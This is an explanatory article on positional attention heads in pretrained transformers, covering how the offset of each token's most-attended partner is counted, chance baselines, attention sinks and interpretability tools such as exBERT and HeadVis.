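# Positional attention heads in pretrained transformers: measuring the offset of each token's most-attended partner

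## Attention heads, token positions and offsets

A positional attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It links each token of a text to another token at a fixed distance. The distance is usually one, so the head gathers information from the token just before or just after, whatever that token is. Researchers have found such heads in translation systems of the late 2010s and in more recent open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Once we know how a head spreads its attention and which tokens it can reach, we can recognise a positional head mostly by counting distances.

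### Tokens, layers and heads

Language models process text as tokens. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping frequent words whole and splitting rarer ones into two or more subwords. The English–German translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, has a vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 has 262,000, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Because a word can span several tokens, distances between tokens are not distances between words. The previous token may be the previous word, a comma, or the first half of the same word, and two models that split a sentence differently will give different distances for the same pair of words. BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every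 input and a separator between sentences, and these take up positions like any other token.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. One token can therefore affect another only through attention.

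The attention step runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), and the larger has 24 layers of 16 (384 in total). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads of one layer act independently, each adding its own result to the token's vector, so it is reasonable to examine them one at a time.

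### From scores to the attention matrix

Number the tokens of a text from 1 to n, and write xᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters a layer. A head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query belongs to the attending token, the one that gathers information. The key and the value belong to the attended token, the one it gathers from. With d for the number of components in a key, the whole computation is:

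```
qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q      kᵢ = xᵢ W_K      vᵢ = xᵢ W_V

score:    sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d
weight:   aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)
output:   oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ
```

The second of the three lines is the softmax function, which turns any row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If token i has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the output is 84.4% of the first value vector plus small amounts of the other two. Halving the scores flattens the weights to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, but the first token still has the largest weight because softmax always preserves the ranking of the scores.

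Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 components, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 above or below zero, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. A head can still learn large differences between scores during training, and one that gives almost all its weight to one neighbour has in effect done so.

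The weights aᵢⱼ form the attention matrix, a square table with one row per attending token and one column per attended token. Each row sums to 1. Each head in each layer produces its own matrix for each text, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) labels every weight with its layer and head as well as its two positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. The attention matrix determines which tokens, and the value and output matrices determine what information. Attention weights alone can therefore show a head's source tokens but not what the head copies from them.

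### Offsets, and which of them a model allows

The offset of an attended token is its position j minus the attending token's position i. An offset of −1 means the previous token, 0 means the attending token itself, and +1 means the next token. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) uses the same signs. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts backwards with positive numbers, so its lag of 1 is an offset of −1.

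The possible offsets depend on how the model was trained. BERT and its successor RoBERTa learned by filling gaps in text. The training procedure selects some of the tokens (15% in BERT) and hides most of those, and the network predicts the originals from the text on both sides. Every token can attend to every other, in both directions. GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma are causal models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it. If a token could attend to later tokens, the input would include the answer. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every weight above the diagonal of the attention matrix is zero.

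| Type of attention | Offsets open to token i in a text of n tokens | Token 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | −(i − 1) to n − i | −9 to +40 |
| Causal | −(i − 1) to 0 | −9 to 0 |
| Causal, with a window of w tokens | −(w − 1) to 0, or fewer near the start | −3 to 0 if w = 4 |

A head that attends to the next token can therefore exist in BERT but not in GPT-2. The last row of the table matters for current models because many of their layers are local, meaning they reach only a limited stretch of text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five local layers for every global one, and Gemma 4 keeps that ratio except in its smallest version, which has four. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the local window in Gemma 3 holds 1,024 tokens including the current one, which limits text to offsets from −1023 to 0. Inside an image,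 Gemma 3's tokens can attend in both directions, so a mostly causal model can have some positive offsets.

A previous-token head leaves a plain mark on the attention matrix. The weights below are invented, for a causal head and a text of five tokens:

| Attending token | The | cat | sat | down | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
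| down | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.90** | 0.04 | 0 |
| . | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.04 |

The large weights form a line just below the main diagonal. For a head with offset −2, the line would be one step further down, and for a next-token head in BERT, it would be just above the diagonal. Cheng and colleagues call such lines slashes. The first row is an exception in every causal head because the first token has no predecessor and so gives its full weight to itself. This exception accounts for a fifth of the rows in a five-token text but hardly matters in a text of a thousand tokens.

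### Why a head needs help to find its neighbour

The formulas for scores and weights use i and j only as labels, so the score sᵢⱼ depends on position only if the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ encode it. Suppose that each vector encodes only the identity of its token and that attention runs in both directions. Then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give a head the same three vectors, so each pair of words has the same scores and "dog" has the same output in both sentences. The monograph proves more generally that permuting the input tokens permutes the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A previous-token head is impossible under these conditions, because two copies of a word have identical keys and receive identical weights, however far each is from the token attending to them.

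In practice, removing positional information severely harms masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing tokens. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-style models with and without this information. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which a uniform guess among k tokens scores k. The model with learned position vectors reached 4.06, while the one without positional information stayed at 147.18.

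A causal model differs because its mask lets later tokens attend to more positions. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that causal attention lacks the symmetry under permutation, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) cites that result to explain why such models can do without a position signal. In the first layer, token i still attends to an unordered set of tokens, up to and including itself, but the set has i members. If the text opens with a recognisable start marker, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives that marker a weight of 1/i, from which later layers can recover i.

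Trained models get their information about order in three main ways.

A position embedding is a vector that represents a position in the sequence. The model adds the vector for position i to the input of token i before the first layer. BERT learns these vectors in training. Vaswani and colleagues instead computed them from sines and cosines, which makes the vector for position i + k a linear function of the vector for position i. They hoped this would make it easy for the model to learn attention by relative position.

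Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021), splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster with position than others, and nothing is added to the input. When a query pair at position i is rotated by iθ and a key pair at position j by jθ, their dot product depends on position only through the difference between i and j. Attention scores can therefore depend directly on the offset, and in some heads the rotations reinforce one another at a single offset.

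Some causal models receive no position signal, neither added vectors nor rotations, and have to derive order from the mask or from other layers. Haviv and colleagues found that a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10 without a position signal, compared with 13.05 with learned position embeddings.

Such a model still depends on token order, despite that narrow gap. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss of their model without a positional signal rose from about 4 to about 11. The gap is also wider against some alternatives. A method that penalises attention scores in proportion to distance reached 12.51 in the same comparison, and *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a model with RoPE stayed ahead of one without a positional signal throughout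 a training run on 16 billion tokens.

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the first Gemma models use RoPE, but newer models increasingly mix positional schemes within one network. Gemma 4 uses ordinary RoPE in its local layers and p-RoPE, which rotates only a fraction of the dimension pairs, in its global layers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with RoPE in the local layers and no positional signal in the global layers. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) report in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that Kimi K3 also has no positional signal in its global layers. They argue that the local layers in between supply information about which tokens are near. Two heads in the same model may therefore attend to a neighbouring token by quite different means, so it makes sense to keep offset counts separate by layer.

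### Why anyone measures offsets

The main reason is the number of heads. Voita and colleagues had to sort 48 heads in the encoder of their translation model, the part that processes the source sentence. Muse Glimmer has 1,664 heads (52 layers of 32), too many for anyone to inspect their attention matrices by eye across a useful range of texts.

Voita and colleagues sorted attention heads into three roles: attention to an adjacent token, attention along a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, and attention to the rarest words in the sentence. To test for the grammatical role, they had to run a parser over a large set of sentences and compare its output with the attention weights. They could test for adjacency using only the weights, by finding the largest weight in each row, subtracting one token's position from the other's, and counting how often each offset occurred.

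The count also protects against mistaking a positional head for a grammatical one. Adjectives in English usually stand right beside their nouns, so a head that always attends to a neighbour will look like a head for adjectives. On one of the data sets that Voita and colleagues used, always guessing the most common relative position found a noun's adjective 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the best head.

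## Recording the offset of the most-attended token

The count that Voita and colleagues used to find adjacent tokens works just as well for any other distance. For a given head, we record the offset of each attending token's maximum-attention target, which is the token that receives the largest weight. The head's maximum-offset distribution is the percentage of attending tokens, over many sentences, whose target lies at each offset. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) plotted such distributions to examine language models trained on sentences with randomly ordered words.

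### The count, step by step

The procedure needs a trained model, a set of sentences and access to the attention weights:

```
for each sentence:
    run the sentence through the model
    for each layer, each head and each attending token i:
        t = the position j at which a[i][j] is largest
        add 1 to count[layer, head, t − i]
```

Let N be the number of attending tokens in all the sentences together, and H the number of heads in a layer. The percentage at offset k is then:

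```
one head:    P(k) = 100 × count[layer, head, k] / N
one layer:   P(k) = 100 × Σ_heads count[layer, head, k] / (H × N)
```

The percentages for a head or a layer sum to 100 over all offsets. Softmax preserves the ranking of the scores, so the raw scores give the same targets as the weights. Recording only the targets also saves space, since a text of 4,096 tokens gives each head a matrix of 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 target positions.

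Here is a small example with invented weights, for a head that can attend in both directions:

| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Target | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 3 | −1 |

The most-attended token is at offset −1 for three of the four tokens (75%) and at +1 for the other (25%). The exception is token 1, which has no previous token. This head attends most to the previous token whenever there is one, so if we leave out token 1's row, the share at offset −1 rises to 100%.

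The first token in a sentence has no previous token, so even a perfect previous-token head scores below 100%. On sentences of eight tokens, it reaches seven out of eight, or 87.5%. When sentences differ in length, the maximum is 1 − 1/L, where L is the mean number of tokens per sentence, so a perfect head reaches 90% only if L is at least 10. A head that always attends two tokens back reaches 90% only if L is at least 20, because the first two tokens in each sentence have no partner at that distance.

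We can correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens that have a partner at offset k, which is n − |k| in a sentence of n tokens. Cheng and colleagues do so when they average the weights along a slash. But the corrected percentages no longer add up to 100, and those for the longest offsets are based on very few tokens. In a 20-token sentence, for example, only one token has a partner 19 places back.

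### What chance gives

A head whose most-attended token was random would also produce a peak near offset 0, so such a peak does not prove that a head is positional. The baselines below, like the ceilings above, are this report's own calculations.

Suppose that attention runs in both directions and that each token's target is equally likely to be any of the n tokens in the sentence. All n² pairs of attending token and target are then equally likely. There are n − |k| pairs at offset k, because the target would fall outside the sentence for the other |k| tokens, so offset k has probability (n − |k|)/n². A plot of this probability against k is a triangle with its peak at 0, even though every target is equally likely.

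In a causal model, token i chooses among only i tokens, itself included, so each has probability 1/i. An offset of −k is open to tokens k + 1 to n. Averaging over the whole sentence gives:

```
P(−k) = (1/n) × [ 1/(k+1) + 1/(k+2) + … + 1/n ]
```

For sentences of 20 tokens the two baselines are:

| Offset | Both directions | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.75% | impossible |
| 0 | 5.00% | 18.0% |
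| −1 | 4.75% | 13.0% |
| −2 | 4.50% | 10.5% |
| −5 | 3.75% | 6.6% |
| −10 | 2.50% | 3.3% |
| −19 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The causal baseline is steeper because early tokens have few positions to attend to. Token 1 must attend to itself, which contributes 5 of the 18 percentage points at offset 0. Token 2 is equally likely to attend to itself or token 1, which adds 2.5 points at each of the offsets 0 and −1. In sentences of this length, a causal model's head that puts 13% of its targets on the previous token is at chance level and shows no preference for that token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the chance level at −1 falls to about 0.65%, so even a modest preference stands out.

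When attention runs in both directions, dividing each offset's count by the number of tokens that have a partner at that offset makes the baseline 1/n everywhere. A causal baseline still falls with distance after this correction, from 13.7% at offset −1 to 5% at −19 in 20-token sentences. In a local layer, once a token has a full window of w tokens behind it, each permitted offset has a chance of 1/w, so the local and global layers of one model need different baselines.

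Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses the attention weights instead of the maxima and builds a chance level into the measure. Xu divides a head's attention to the previous token by a uniform baseline of 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of target tokens. With one target in a 256-token sequence, the baseline is 0.39%. Xu counts a head as a previous-token head if this ratio is at least 100, which would require a weight of 0.39. However, the printed formula cannot have produced the reported scores. No weight exceeds 1, so the ratio could never exceed 255 in such a sequence, yet Xu reports values between a million and ten million for some heads. Dividing by the average weight that the other tokens actually receive would give figures of that size, and a head would then need a weight of only about 0.28 to qualify.

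Xu also estimates a noise level from each model when testing for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Xu scores the heads on randomly chosen target positions, with 500 draws per model, and takes the 99th percentile as the level that a real preference should exceed. The same approach would work for offsets, without assuming that the most-attended offsets are uniformly distributed when a head has no preference.

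That assumption can overstate the role of position, because tokens related by content also tend to be close together. A head that attends from a noun to its adjective, for example, will often show an offset of −1 without using position. Random text removes this confound, because grammar cannot cause a peak there. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies a previous-token head partly by its mean attention to the previous token on sequences of random tokens. Cheng and colleagues tested their heads on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, each token drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary.

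### Choices that change the plot

Researchers have to decide whether to count special tokens, such as BERT's start marker and separators. Suppose token 6 of 12 gives a weight of 0.80 to a separator at position 12 and 0.15 to token 5. Its offset is +6 if we include the separator, and −1 if we ignore the separator and take the largest remaining weight. When every token attends mainly to the separator, each has a different offset, so the plot of offsets is low and flat. Ignoring the separator can produce a sharp peak at −1 even though the weights behind it are small, so researchers who do this should also report the percentage of tokens whose largest weight went to a separator.

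Voita and colleagues ignore the end-of-sentence symbol when they calculate a head's average maximum weight and its accuracy on grammatical relations, because they do not consider the symbol a real token. They do not mention this exclusion in their rule for positional heads. Ravishankar and colleagues do not state how they handled special tokens. Cheng and colleagues leave out all entries that involve the first four positions, because early tokens attract unusually large weights.

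The effect of such exclusions is easiest to see in a score computed from the attention weights. TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, includes a detector for previous-token heads. Its default score, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, is the fraction of a head's total attention that goes from each token to the one immediately before it. Users can exclude attention to the start token and attention from each token to itself. In the invented five-token matrix for "The cat sat down.", every token after the first gives 0.90 of its attention to its predecessor, and the score is 72% with everything included. Excluding attention to the first token raises it to 90%, and excluding self-attention as well raises it to 97%.

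Subwords cause a different problem. If a tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", a head that attends from the second piece to the first has a token offset of −1 but a word offset of 0. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that does this with long words. It also attends from the last three digits of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and from one line break to the previous one. Counting offsets in tokens would show a peak at −1 for this head, and the peak would grow with the number of long words in the text, even though the head does not generally attend to the previous token.

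Counting in words would remove the false peak, but it would also lower the scores of true previous-token heads, because only the first piece of each word has its previous token in another word. If a text averages 1.3 tokens per word, a perfect previous-token head would score about 77% at a word offset of −1 and 23% at 0. Token offsets are better for studying how a model uses position, because positions are assigned to tokens, while word offsets are more useful for comparison with grammar. Either way, models with different vocabularies are hard to compare. Ravishankar and colleagues' smaller models have a vocabulary of 5,000 pieces, a sixth the size of BERT's, so their tokenizer splits the same sentence into more tokens.

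Sentence length affects both the ceiling and the chance level, and the result also depends on how we combine sentences. For a perfect previous-token head and two sentences, one of 5 tokens and one of 45, pooling all 50 tokens gives 96% at offset −1. Averaging the two sentences' percentages gives 89%, because the short sentence then counts as much as the long one. Using texts of equal length avoids this problem. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of rotary position embedding, averaged attention maps over 100 sequences of exactly 4,096 tokens. At that length, the first token's lack of a predecessor lowers a previous-token head's percentage by only 0.02 points.

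Models that attend in both directions without any position signal produce ties systematically, because two copies of a word always receive equal attention. Standard software usually returns the first of several equal maxima. If token 5 attends most to the word "the", and "the" is at positions 4 and 8, the software will record −1 and never +3. Over many sentences, this creates a false preference for earlier tokens. Rounding can produce ties in other models too, especially where a head spreads its weights almost evenly. Splitting the count equally among the tied tokens removes the bias. Ravishankar and colleagues included a model without position embeddings in their comparison but do not state how they resolved ties.

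Pooling the heads of a layer makes the plot easier to read but hides differences between heads. For example, in a layer of 12 heads applied to 20-token sentences, with attention in both directions, one head might always attend to the previous token while the other 11 choose at random. The first head would put 95% of its targets at −1, the others 4.75% each, and the layer as a whole 12.3%. A layer whose 12 heads each put 12.3% of their targets at −1 would produce the same pooled figure, although it contains no positional head. Pooling is convenient for comparing models, but to find positional heads we need one distribution per head.

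### Full plots, thresholds and ratios

Ravishankar and colleagues kept the whole distribution of offsets. They ran 100 sentences from the Book Corpus, a collection of novels, through two full-scale RoBERTa models and two smaller ones, and plotted the percentage of targets at each offset. Each plot has one line for each of layers 1, 2, 7, 8, 11 and 12. The smaller models have one head per layer, so each line shows a single head. The full-scale models have several heads per layer, and the researchers do not explain how they combined them into one line.

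A hundred sentences are enough to find a large peak. With an average of 15 tokens per sentence, each head has 1,500 attending tokens. If these were independent, the standard error for a true share of 50% would be about 1.3 percentage points, but tokens in the same sentence are not independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Estimates for rare offsets are much less certain, since an offset with a true share of 0.25% would occur only about four times.

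Voita and colleagues reduced the distribution to a yes-or-no decision by calling a head positional if its maximum weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. The rule allows any offset, but every head that met it attended to −1 or +1. It makes heads easy to count and compare across models, but the 90% threshold is a convention, and edge effects can decide borderline cases. On sentences averaging eight tokens, even a perfect previous-token head would fail unless the count left out first tokens, which have no previous token.

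Cheng and colleagues use a related definition based on the weights themselves. They call a head slash-dominant at a given distance if its average weight there is at least 0.1, averaging only over tokens that have a partner at that distance, which removes the edge effect. Under the 90% rule, a weight of 0.3 counts in full if every other weight in the row is smaller, and a weight of 0.4 does not count if another token receives 0.5. In the average, these weights contribute 0.3 and 0.4.

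In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) examined a model that summarises news articles and recorded how often the maximum weight falls on the preceding or following token. This neighbour ratio is the sum of the shares at offsets −1 and +1. By chance it would be 9.5% in a 20-token sentence and about 0.5% in a 400-token article. A head can reach 100% without any correction for edges, because even the first token has a neighbour.

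Combining the two directions hides how a head divides its targets between them. The table applies each procedure to four invented heads, in a text long enough for edge effects and chance hits to be negligible:

| Targets of the head | Full distribution | 90% rule | Neighbour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% at −1, the rest scattered | one peak at −1 | positional | 0.92 |
| 50% at −1, 50% at +1 | two equal peaks | not positional | 1.00 |
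| 100% at −2 | one peak at −2 | positional | 0 |
| 70% at −1, the rest scattered | one lower peak at −1 | not positional | 0.70 |

Only the full distribution of offsets distinguishes all four heads. The head with two equal peaks has the best neighbour ratio but fails the 90% rule. It might always choose the rarer of its two neighbouring words, in which case its choice would depend partly on content. The head at −2 always chooses the same offset, but the neighbour ratio does not detect it.

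A follow-up by the same group, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), applied the ratio to 1,000 randomly chosen articles. The group singled out heads with a ratio of at least 0.8 in the encoder, which reads the article, and at least 0.7 in the decoder, which writes the summary. The decoder ratios are for cross-attention, in which a summary token attends to article tokens. Subtracting their positions has no clear meaning because the tokens belong to different texts. The group therefore describes decoder heads as attending to the preceding, following or currently generated token, which depends on matching words as well as on distance.

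Baan and colleagues left out the decoder's self-attention, where each token of the summary attends to earlier ones. They did so because other researchers more often interpret the remaining kinds of attention, and because the number of available tokens grows with each step, which complicates quantitative analysis. The causal baseline above accounts for that growth by giving each of token i's available targets a probability of 1/i. All current GPT-style models have this kind of attention, so a method that excludes it would be of little use for them.

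### Offset histograms in interactive tools

*ExBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) is a program for exploring BERT and similar models that lets users look at offsets without writing their own code to count them. The user types a sentence, selects a token and one or more heads, and searches a collection of annotated text for tokens at which those heads produce similar output. The program shows the 50 closest matches, with histograms of the parts of speech and grammatical relations involved, and of the offset from each matched token to its most-attended token.

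The developers removed BERT's start marker and separators from the searchable text, which in their case study was *The Wizard of Oz*. When a word was split into several pieces, they gave each piece the whole word's grammatical label. In one example, they selected the token "of" and searched with the first head of BERT's third layer. In all 50 matches, that head attended most to the following token.

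An exBERT histogram resembles a maximum-offset distribution, but it covers only the 50 tokens most similar to the user's selection, which in this example tended to be prepositions like "of". A head could attend from each preposition to the next token and behave differently on other tokens, and the histogram would still show 50 out of 50. Even if the 50 tokens were drawn at random, a perfect score would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share as low as about 94%. The histogram is useful for finding heads that may be positional, which a count over the whole collection can then test.

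HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, starts from a broad sample of text and opens with a scatter plot of heads, with axes the user chooses from a set of measures. Anthropic's public code page, *headvis*, says these measures include a previous-token score and entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. The software also computes a histogram of the distance between attending and attended tokens. When it searches for maximum weights, it skips the first row and column of the attention matrix, so it ignores attention from or to the first token.

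After choosing a head, the user sees example texts grouped into tenths by their largest attention weight, from weakest to strongest. Colours show each token's maximum weight, and pointing at a token shows where it attends. Lists of the tokens that attend or receive attention most strongly on average help to separate position from content. From a histogram of distances alone, the digit head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would look like a previous-token head, but the examples show that it links pieces of words and numbers. Luger and colleagues then varied the year in a prompt and found that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, which offset counts could not have shown.

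Neuronpedia has made the tool available for many open models. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported a total of 37 models and more than 36,000 heads, all measured on the same collection of text. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page includes a panel for the distribution of distances between attending and attended tokens. The search function on the *Gemma-3-12B-IT* page, which covers the instruction-tuned version, ranks the model's 768 heads by induction score, previous-token score, entropy or attention to the token itself. Only the previous-token score and attention to the token itself correspond to fixed offsets (−1 and 0), so to find a head that attends two or three tokens back, the user has to open the distance distributions of individual heads or run the full count.

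## What the maximum leaves out

In a footnote, Ravishankar and colleagues call their method "somewhat limited" because it examines only the largest weight that each token gives. They promise fuller plots of the attention distributions in an appendix, but the appendix has none. The published version, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the same footnote and also lacks the plots. Its three appendix figures show correlations between position embeddings, the lengths of grammatical relations in a set of parsed sentences, and how well a small classifier recovers those relations from a model's internal vectors. The published plots therefore show how often the largest weight falls at each offset, but not how large that weight is or where the rest of the weight goes.

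### Three heads on twenty tokens

Suppose three bidirectional attention heads read the same text of 20 tokens, and token 20 is a separator like BERT's. The table gives invented weights that apply to every attending token from 2 to 20. We leave out token 1 because it has no previous token.

| Head | Previous token | Separator | Each remaining token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
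| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

Heads A and B have identical maximum-offset distributions, with 100% of targets at −1. The previous token's score exceeds the other scores by 5.14 in head A and by only 0.19 in head B, but either lead is enough to make it the most-attended token in every row. The two heads pass on very different information. The previous token's value vector supplies 90% of head A's output. Head B's output is about 99% a plain average of all 20 value vectors, and the previous token contributes an extra 1%.

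Some heads in trained models spread their attention almost as thinly as head B. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention. A maximum-offset plot gives the most-attended tokens of such a head the same weight as those of a head that puts 90% of its attention on one token.

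Head C has the opposite problem. It gives the previous token 0.45, far more than head B does, but it always gives the separator more. Token 2's target is therefore at offset +18, token 3's is at +17, and so on down to 0 for token 20, which is the separator. Each offset from 0 to +18 accounts for one of the 19 targets, or 5.3%, and offset −1 never appears.

The result for head C is also unstable. If slightly more than 0.05 of the attention weight moved from the separator to the previous token, the share of targets at −1 would jump from 0% to 100%. A small difference between two models' attention weights can therefore produce a large difference between their plots.

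### Attention sinks

The separator in head C is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its content. Softmax makes every row of weights sum to 1, so a head must distribute its attention among the tokens even when none of them is useful.

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. Each passage consisted of two paragraphs with a separator after each, so in a passage of 128 tokens, an even spread would have given the two separators only 1.6% of the attention. Heads in the early layers favoured the start marker, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. A second version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The researchers point out that the start marker and separators appear in every input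 and are never hidden during training. Full stops and commas are the most common other tokens apart from "the".

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to a separator works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when a head's usual function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words that are not nouns attend to a separator. If separators instead collected information about a whole passage for other heads to read, they should attend broadly to the passage. But in the heads that process them, separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

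They also tested the idea with gradients, calculating how strongly BERT's prediction error would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradients for separators were very small, so giving a separator slightly more or less attention would hardly change the model's output. This supports the no-op explanation, although gradients describe only small changes and do not show what would happen if the separators were missing.

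A sink that receives more than half of the weight in a row is always the most-attended token. A smaller sink can also be the most-attended token if the head spreads its remaining attention widely. If two separators share half of the weight equally, each has 0.25, and the plot records one of them unless an ordinary token receives more than 0.25. A flat line for BERT's middle layers could therefore mean that they have no positional heads, or that their positional heads give more weight to separators than to the token at their preferred offset.

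Sinks can also make heads appear to prefer nearby tokens. Suppose every token in a causal model attends most to the first token. A sentence of n tokens then contributes one target at each offset from 0 to −(n − 1). Offset −5 occurs once in every sentence of at least six tokens, but offset −25 occurs only in sentences of at least 26. Pooling sentences of different lengths therefore makes the line fall with distance even though no head prefers nearby tokens, and using texts of equal length removes this slope.

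In current causal models, the sinks are usually at the start of the text, so Cheng and colleagues, who studied Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in 2026, leave the first four positions out of their averages. This exclusion matters more at long offsets. Suppose every token in a 6,000-token text gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1. Including token 1 would raise the average weight at offset −1 by only 0.0001, since only token 2 has it as its previous token. At offset −5000, just 1,000 tokens have a partner, so a single weight of 0.8 raises the average by 0.0008. Cheng and colleagues look for average weights of 0.1 at short offsets and 0.001 at long ones, so a sink could account for most of a result at a long offset but hardly any of one at a short offset.

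### Measures that use all the weights

Several measures use more of the attention matrix. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the text, "mean" is an average over attending tokens, and every result is then averaged over many texts.

```
average weight at offset k:  w(k)    = Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₊ₖ / (n − |k|)
weighted histogram:          h(k)    = Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₊ₖ / n
confidence:                  c       = mean of maxⱼ aᵢⱼ
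entropy:                     H       = mean of −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ
mean distance:               D       = mean of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |j − i|
positional remainder:        r(i, j) = aᵢⱼ − w(j − i)
```

The first two sums run over the tokens that have a partner at offset k. Four of the measures reduce a head to one number, once we choose an offset for the first. The three invented heads compare as follows:

| Measure, over tokens 2 to 20 | Head A | Head B | Head C |
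|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets at −1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average weight at −1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.62 | 2.995 | 0.69 |
| Mean distance, in tokens | 1.58 | 6.44 | 5.40 |

Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant at offset k if w(k), its average attention weight at that offset, reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.1 for offsets from 0 to −4. They estimated the averages from 500 documents in LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts, and cut each document to 6,000 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an average weight of about 0.0014 at offset −1, so the threshold is roughly 70 times that weight.

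A head can pass this threshold and still give 90% of its attention to other tokens. It can also pass at several offsets at once. One head in the first layer of Llama-3-8B has an average weight of 0.180 at −2, 0.159 at −3, 0.109 at −4 and at least 0.1 at −1, so more than half of its attention goes to the four preceding tokens. If the previous token received slightly more than the others in every row, a maximum-offset plot would show a single peak at −1.

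The average does not show how evenly the weight is distributed over attending tokens. A head that always gives the previous token a weight of 0.1 has the same average as one that gives it full weight at every tenth token and none elsewhere. The second head probably responds to what the tokens are. The average also depends on the input. In one head of Gemma-7B, the average weight at −1 was 0.333 on documents but 0.752 on random tokens, so the head would pass a threshold of 0.5 only on the random tokens.

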